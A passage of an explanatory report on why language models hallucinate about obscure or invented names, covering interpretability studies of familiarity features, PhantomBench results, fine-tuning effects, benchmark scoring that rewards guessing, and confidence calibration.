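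The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The "unknown" feature was active for 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. The "unknown" feature therefore failed to activate for between about a quarter and nearly half of the titles, perhaps partly because song titles often reuse common phrases or the names of older songs.

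### Steering a model to decline or invent

To find out whether these features affect what an assistant does, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. The technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

Researchers strengthened the "known" and "unknown" features in the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced how often the model declined. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the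 "known" feature was strengthened.

The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the hidden state, so it may have pushed the network into states that never occur in normal use. The results also didn't change smoothly with steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about a player of that name. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player.

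A second experiment gives better evidence that the feature matters in normal use. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could add anything along the "unknown" direction. The modified model declined to answer far less often. For the steering results, the researchers used randomly chosen features as a comparison.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found also controlled when the assistant declined to answer. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a familiarity signal by itself, and post-training probably connects that signal to the words "I don't have information about this". The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar in direction but weaker, and in Llama, strengthening the "known" feature did not make the model decline less.

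The features also affect recall. Some attention heads extract attributes from the subject's hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, one such head responded to the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard by promoting "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make a model both more likely to decline and less likely to extract what little it has stored. The evidence for this second effect varies by model. The top "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B.

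A model can have this signal without reporting it accurately. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "yes" even for entities it had got entirely wrong. Steering with the "unknown" feature made "yes" less likely for known entities, and steering with the "known" feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones.

### Declining as the default

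Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant that declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. They replaced parts of the network with features that are easier to interpret, then traced how those features strengthened or suppressed one another as the model processed a single prompt.

The model's behaviour depended on whether it was acting as an assistant. It completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", which is reasonable because a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport. It apologised and declined to answer only when the researchers asked it, as a user would, which sport Batkin plays.

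In the second case, features related to sport still pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder toward an apology. These features received input from others that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also pushed toward an apology, and they too seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared.

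To answer a question, the model has to suppress the "can't answer" features that are active by default. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model then answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers think they have identified only part of the mechanism.

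The experiments on Gemma centre on a feature that becomes active for unknown names and promotes declining to answer. In Claude, the push to decline is already there, and recognising the name removes it. The two accounts could be compatible, because Claude's unfamiliar-name features also contribute to declining. In both models, whether the model declines depends on how strongly it recognises the name.

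### Half-familiar names

This mechanism should work well for people the model has never encountered and for very famous people, such as Michael Jordan. It is less reliable for someone whose name the model recognises but about whom it has learned little. For example, when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write.

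For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their colleagues. The model declined, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. In the Karpathy prompt, several of those features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features that promote declining. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

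An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the default push toward declining has a strength of 5, and recognising a name subtracts from it. Batkin's name subtracts 0, Jordan's 9 and Karpathy's 6. The last two numbers exceed 5, so the model answers about both Jordan and Karpathy. But the calculation doesn't take into account whether the model can name a paper. Once the model starts to answer, it has to produce a title, and a famous paper on deep learning is a plausible pattern-based guess for a deep learning researcher.

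The way models learn makes it likely that they will recognise some people's names without knowing particular facts about them. Every mention of a person can make the name more familiar, whatever the mention is about. To learn a particular fact, a model needs documents that contain both the name and that fact, as Kandpal and colleagues found. If Halvard Quenby's name appeared in 300 papers on Norwegian mosses and only two documents gave his birthplace, a model might recognise him as a botanist long before it learned where he was born. It would then be more likely to invent a birthplace for him than for someone whose name it had never seen.

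The position of the signal adds to the problem, because a feature at the last token of a name can't depend on the words after it. The feature has the same strength in "Halvard Quenby was born in which town?" as in "Halvard Quenby studied which plants?" Later layers and later tokens could still combine the name with the question, and Claude's "known answer" features may do some of this. But the Karpathy example suggests that these features can also respond to the name alone. Anthropic's researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or just a guess based on which names are familiar.

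A model can also give a false answer about a name it recognizes. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering worked on this answer too.

### Whether hidden states can predict errors

Familiarity alone can't reveal the Karpathy error, so several groups have looked inside the network for other signs that a particular answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues searched an assistant version of Gemma with 2 billion weights for features that differed, just before the reply began, between correct and incorrect answers. They left out questions the model declined. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen error and a randomly chosen correct answer in the right order 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary web text,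 the same feature was active in sentences about undisclosed or unknown information, such as one saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

Other researchers have trained probes for the same purpose. Gottesman and Geva used the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, Yüksekgönül and colleagues used the model's attention to the name, and Orgad and colleagues used the hidden state at the final token. Each group found that its signal was related to whether the model's answers were correct. This work supports the idea that models have some internal information about their own errors, even when they state them confidently.

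Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, dispute this interpretation. They argue that hidden states mostly show whether a model is drawing on something it has stored about the subject, not whether the answer is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use that association to complete a correct sentence about where he studied or a false one about where he was born. The internal process could be much the same in both cases.

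To test this, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences based on Wikidata triples. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as an associated hallucination, meaning it relied on something stored about the subject. They classed all other errors as unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

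They then trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the AUROC scores for Llama.

| Signal used by the detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
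| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detectors worked well on unassociated hallucinations. On associated ones, the model's own probabilities were no better than chance, and the best probe was only moderately better. Mistral's results were similar. Page views, in the last row, come from outside the model and contain no information about any particular answer, yet they detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from recognising which subjects are obscure.

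Hidden states at the end of the prompt showed the same division. By layer 25 of Llama, the states for correct answers and for associated hallucinations had spread out, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The states for unassociated hallucinations stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because they had received little information about the subject and mostly reflected the wording of the prompt. In these cases, the model also spread its probability over more answers.

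The method itself partly produces the division between the two kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues selected the errors that depended most on the subject, as recalled answers do, and then found that these errors resembled recall. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that damaging the hidden states directly produced the same pattern. The sorting doesn't undermine their main point, which requires only that a substantial number of such errors exist and that the detectors miss them. But the best probe's score of 0.69 suggests that hidden states contain some information about errors beyond the subject's familiarity.

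The two sides also disagree less about obscure subjects than about famous ones. For subjects in the least viewed third of popularity levels, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 5% were correct and 1% were associated hallucinations. At the most popular level, the figures were 34%, 52% and 14%. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors on obscure subjects and 29% of those on popular ones, so most errors on obscure subjects should be of the kind that probes can detect.

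However, a detector that labeled every answer about an obscure subject as wrong would be right 95% of the time. Finding the few correct answers is harder. The scores in the table combine subjects of every popularity level, so they don't show how well a probe would find those answers.

Training a model to decline questions also worked better for unassociated hallucinations than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations while keeping its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it then declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of the questions that had led to errors of that kind. All these tests used short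 sentence completions and two fairly small models, and none involved asking a model how confident it was.

### Questions about concepts that don't exist

Studies of hidden states show which signals a network contains, but not how often an assistant acts on them. PhantomBench, a benchmark by Jung and Gonen, tests this with more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. The earlier discussion of dates covered its questions about when and where these concepts originated.

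The invented names resemble real ones because a program built them from parts of real ones. It made terms by joining pieces of existing words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", and substituting the result for a word in a real phrase, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It made entities by combining a common pattern such as "Battle for" with a rarer word such as "Wagner". The researchers then searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded any name that appeared in it. A few of the remaining names may still refer to real things that the collection missed or that appeared after 2023.

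Two people rated a sample of the invented names alongside real but rare ones. They rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real ones, but the invented entities as less specific. "Delta Air train crash", for example, is vague enough for a model to connect it with some real event, though Gemma 3 12B even placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York.

Jung and Gonen ran the full benchmark on six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights and tested 15 others on smaller samples. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels agreed well with those of four human judges on a sample of 120.

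The six models' average hallucination rate, again the share of replies that did not abstain, was 16.2% when they were asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages considerably, with rates of 46.5% and 86.7%. Without it, the averages would still differ, at about 10% and 23%.

The gap was much wider in some models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted only 4% of invented terms as real at its low reasoning setting, but explained the meaning of 55% and gave a place of origin for 73%. A question about meaning or place presupposes that the concept exists, and a model that continues from that assumption may never check it. The prompts also didn't invite the model to say that it didn't know. Such an invitation had almost eliminated hallucination in most of the models tested on SyntHal, but users rarely add one,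 so the PhantomBench prompts are probably closer to ordinary use.

Even a reply that abstains can contain an invented fact. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related concepts. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of the whole sample, included something false or non-existent.

### Effects of size, reasoning and specialisation

Larger models recall more rare facts, but they didn't consistently abstain more often. The table gives hallucination rates for two model families.

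| Model | Terms: meaning | Entities: meaning | Entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 22.8% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.9% | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 8.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 13.7% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.9% | 23.9% | 36.2% |

In the Qwen family, hallucination mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose sharply in the largest model. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on all three kinds of question. Size may not be the cause, because developers can train models of different sizes differently. But a larger model could plausibly recognize more parts of an invented name and have more related facts to build an answer from.

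Reasoning models had some of the highest hallucination rates on questions that presuppose that the concept exists, but this comparison is between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, raising reasoning effort from low to medium lowered the rate from 55% to 41% on questions about a term's meaning, and from 73% to 44% on questions about its place of origin. Jung and Gonen infer that more reasoning does not by itself cause more hallucination.

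The figures for medium effort are hard to interpret because the model often reached its token limit before it gave an answer, and the rates count only finished replies. It answered 80% of the questions about the meaning of terms but only 25% of those about place. If it tended to reach the limit on questions where it would otherwise have invented an answer, part of the improvement could come from excluding those replies. At high effort it finished so few replies that the researchers reported no rates.

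Training on a specialised subject had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model (76% compared with 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal model, on invented legal terms (90% compared with 64%). Training on legal text may make more legal-sounding phrases familiar to a model, which would be another case of the half-familiar problem. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

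The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the open ones have 14 billion weights or fewer, so their rates are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstained on invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Abstaining often is useful only if the model still answers questions about familiar concepts. Jung and Gonen therefore repeated the questions with real concepts that appeared at least 500 times in their text collection. Most models abstained much less often on these than on invented ones. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Their high abstention rates on invented concepts seem to come partly from a general tendency to abstain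 rather than from better detection of unfamiliar names.

They also tested real concepts that appeared no more than 15 times. They compared abstention rates on invented and rare concepts for eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of concepts (terms and entities), which gave 64 pairs of rates. The correlation was 0.755, compared with 0.322 between invented and common concepts. Squaring these correlations shows that abstention on invented concepts accounts for about 57% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and about 10% on common ones.

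Some of the correlation must come from differences in caution between models, since each model contributes eight of the 64 pairs. A cautious model will abstain often on both invented and rare concepts. But general caution should also raise the correlation with common concepts, which was much lower. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, using much the same mix of replies, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for context. When they abstained on common concepts, they more often treated the concept as existing and replied that it had no particular date or place.

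These results suggest that the models tested treat a real concept with a handful of mentions much like one that doesn't exist. That makes invented concepts a convenient test, because researchers don't need to look up a correct answer for each one. But abstaining is always right when the concept is invented, whereas with a rare concept the model may have been able to recall the answer. The correlation covers only how often the models abstained, not how accurate they were when they answered.

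## How later training decides between guessing and declining

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question about it. It learns to detect unfamiliar names during pretraining, but post-training largely determines whether it then replies "I don't know". If someone asks where Halvard Quenby was born, the assistant's reply therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it to handle other questions it couldn't answer.

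### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a simple rule for what a fine-tuned model does when a question goes beyond its knowledge. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the target answers. If the base model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning can build on that association. Otherwise, the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. The best it can do while ignoring the individual question is

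$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Each has a question $x_i$ and a training signal $s_i$, such as a target answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The formula gives a single distribution over answers, $P(y)$, for all of these questions. Kang and colleagues call this distribution an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

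Under the usual loss, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the target answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data has 100 questions about the birthplaces of people the base model knows nothing about, and the target answer to 40 of them is London. The best blind guess then gives London a probability of 40%. If the target for all 100 is "I don't know", it gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%.

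The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how little probability the base model gave to the right answer. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They fine-tuned another on data in which only the familiar questions had this even spread, and the right answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached 50% each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

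A second experiment used TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. A model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often instead. A third model had the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Examples of abstaining therefore help only if they match the gaps in the model's own knowledge, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of hard questions made for another model.

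Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Under one set of rewards, a right answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored $-3$. A random guess among four options then averages $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points, which is better than abstaining, and models trained this way guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it was better than a random guess, and the models learned to abstain on those questions.

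The theory covers entirely unfamiliar questions, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when a question is partly familiar. A half-familiar name, for example, can make a model less likely to decline even when it lacks the fact.

### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

If the blind-guess account is right, a developer can teach a model to guess by fine-tuning it on correct answers that it cannot derive from its earlier training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such fine-tuning on Google's PaLM 2-S, using questions made from Wikidata triples.

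The researchers first had to find out what the base model knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used the results to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | Correct answers | Share of questions |
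|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some sampled answers right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. For each set, they trained one copy of the model until its accuracy on separate questions peaked, which took 5 to 10 passes through the data, and another for 50 passes, by which time it had memorised the whole set. The test questions were about facts not in the fine-tuning sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

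The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference up to that point. With longer training, they did real damage. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

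Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If the model learned every example in a set that was half unknown facts, the last term would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage to existing knowledge is clearer when a model is trained only on unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model answered only 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when the researchers stopped training at peak performance. The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

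Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge, which fits the blind-guess account. Other explanations are possible. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Fine-tuning may also overwrite stored facts, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. Test accuracy can't separate these explanations, because a model answers wrongly whether it has lost a fact or guesses instead of recalling it.

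Developers can limit the harm by stopping fine-tuning early or by leaving out unknown facts. But fine-tuning on only the best-known facts gave a lower peak accuracy (40.5% for "highly known" facts) than fine-tuning on "maybe known" ones (43.6%), apparently because the latter trained the model to recall facts it had learned less well. The study covers one model and short answers. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta applied the same principle to Llama 3, keeping the fine-tuning examples consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining.

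### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose training methods and compare finished models, and most tests measure accuracy. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scoring, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average. Even a birthday guessed at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

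Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scored answers from 1 to 10 and could give "I don't know" partial credit, though possibly less than a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the problem, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

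Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. Abstaining still earns zero. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it can expect $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points. At 75% it breaks even, and at 50% it can expect to lose a whole point. If "Bergen" has a 12% chance of being Quenby's birthplace, answering costs about 2.5 points on average. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.)

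| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The rewards in Kang and colleagues' second experiment follow the same logic. A model gains two points for a right answer and loses three for a wrong one, so the penalty is 1.5 times the reward, and the model should answer only when it is more than 60% sure.

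Exams such as the American SAT used to penalise wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question's instructions, and to do so in the main benchmarks. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do best under every scoring rule by abstaining whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold, whereas a hidden penalty favours a cautious model under some rules and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues call this use of the threshold behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

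### Testing stated penalties on recent models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried the proposal on four commercial models in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

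The table shows results for questions that did not mention scoring. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

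The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If the scoring had deducted about half a point or more per error, the check would have raised all four scores.

When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so for that case the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. That version might have raised ordinary accuracy even without a stated rule, so the result for zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

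The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and GPT-5's score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. But the models remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the check, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Stating the penalty for an error is therefore not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

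Kalai and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. For example, a wrong weight limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also provides no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess Bergen".

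The argument also depends on how strongly benchmarks shape models. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. Experiments such as those by Kang and colleagues show that training rewards change how often a model abstains. Public leaderboards plausibly influence which rewards developers choose, but neither paper measures how much.

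### Training for reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. If a right answer earns a reward and everything else earns nothing, the model has the same incentive to guess as it does on an accuracy benchmark. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that such training can make models abstain less.

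The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one example, a user gives the dose of a dog's medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

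To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from. The DeepSeek R1 model was based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 was based on Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions they should have declined, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, where they often made up the missing information.

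Tülu 3 is a family of models with a released copy from each stage of post-training, so the effects of the stages can be compared. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced it. Giving the s1.1 model more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy on four datasets, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

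The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models carry information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. In these cases, the models seem to have a signal of doubt but fail to use it when they reply. Kirichenko and colleagues got both kinds of model to abstain more often with a system prompt that described when to abstain, although they doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

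Most of these questions would stump a person too, whereas a question about an obscure birthplace has an answer that the model may or may not have stored. The closest match is a set of questions about facts that changed after a model's training, on which models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence on reasoning is mixed. In PhantomBench, more reasoning effort lowered one model's hallucination rate, and OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. Reasoning also helps models recall facts. The reduction in abstention may therefore come mainly from what training rewards, which developers can change.

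### Training models to state their confidence

Several newer methods train models to give a probability with each answer, or test how well they do it. Software can then apply whatever threshold suits the use, such as showing only answers above 75%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) grades these probabilities with the Brier score. This counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the gap between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. For example, a model that states 60% scores 0.16 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected score by stating the actual chance that its answer is right. The benchmark treats a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would give an unfair advantage to models that refuse the hardest questions.

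Good calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to trust. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model that is right 40% of the time could state 40% confidence for every answer and appear well calibrated. Its confidence would then be the same for right and wrong answers.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with a training target that mixes two numbers. The model answers a question several times, and the target confidence for attempt $i$ is

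$$c_i^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) z_i$$

Here $q$ is the share of attempts that were right, and $z_i$ is 1 if this attempt was right and 0 if not. Suppose three of ten attempts are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The target is 65% for each right answer and 15% for each wrong one. The average target over all ten attempts is still 30%, the model's accuracy on the question. The first term trains the model to estimate how hard the question is, and the second trains it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

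Such training can work. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most wrong answers came with high confidence before training and much lower confidence afterwards, and the model's reasoning accuracy did not fall. Without specific training, confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy even in strong models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked models about events on a prediction market and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap ranged from 12 to 39.5 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.2 at an extra-high reasoning setting. Forecasting differs from recalling a stored fact, though, so these figures are weak evidence about questions like Quenby's birthplace.

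### The cost of declining

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some right answers by declining. Suppose its confidence is 60% on each of 100 questions and it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%. It declines all 100, which avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Declining is the better choice if the penalty is 3 points for each wrong answer, but a poor one for someone who wants a lead to check in a library.

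Real models also misjudge what they know. Cheang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama declined questions it had previously answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues measured a similar loss when they fine-tuned a model on a set of half known and half unknown facts and changed the target for the unknown ones to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so it got about 36% of the full set right.

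| Target for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The share of questions the model answered correctly fell by about 7 percentage points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by about 35. The new targets also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 passes, accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, though the model answered slightly fewer questions.

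In longer replies, a model can leave out a doubtful detail and still be useful. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to do this when writing biographies and plots of films and books. A reply gained 2 points for each true statement and lost 3 for each false one. Checking every statement against a source during training would have been too slow, so they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score.

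A reward model can hallucinate too. One trained on text from GPT-3.5 learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, because the text contained many true statements about subjects unfamiliar to the reward model. The researchers trained another on text generated by the same base model, Llama 2 7B. Claims about unfamiliar subjects in that text were mostly false, so this reward model learned to give them low scores. In the biographies, 53% of the statements were true with the first reward model, 64% with the second, and 47% with ordinary fine-tuning. For plots, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%, respectively.

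The model trained with the cautious reward model made at least as many true statements as the ordinary fine-tuned model, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The cautiously trained model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, a description that still contained one error.

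## Measured accuracy on obscure facts

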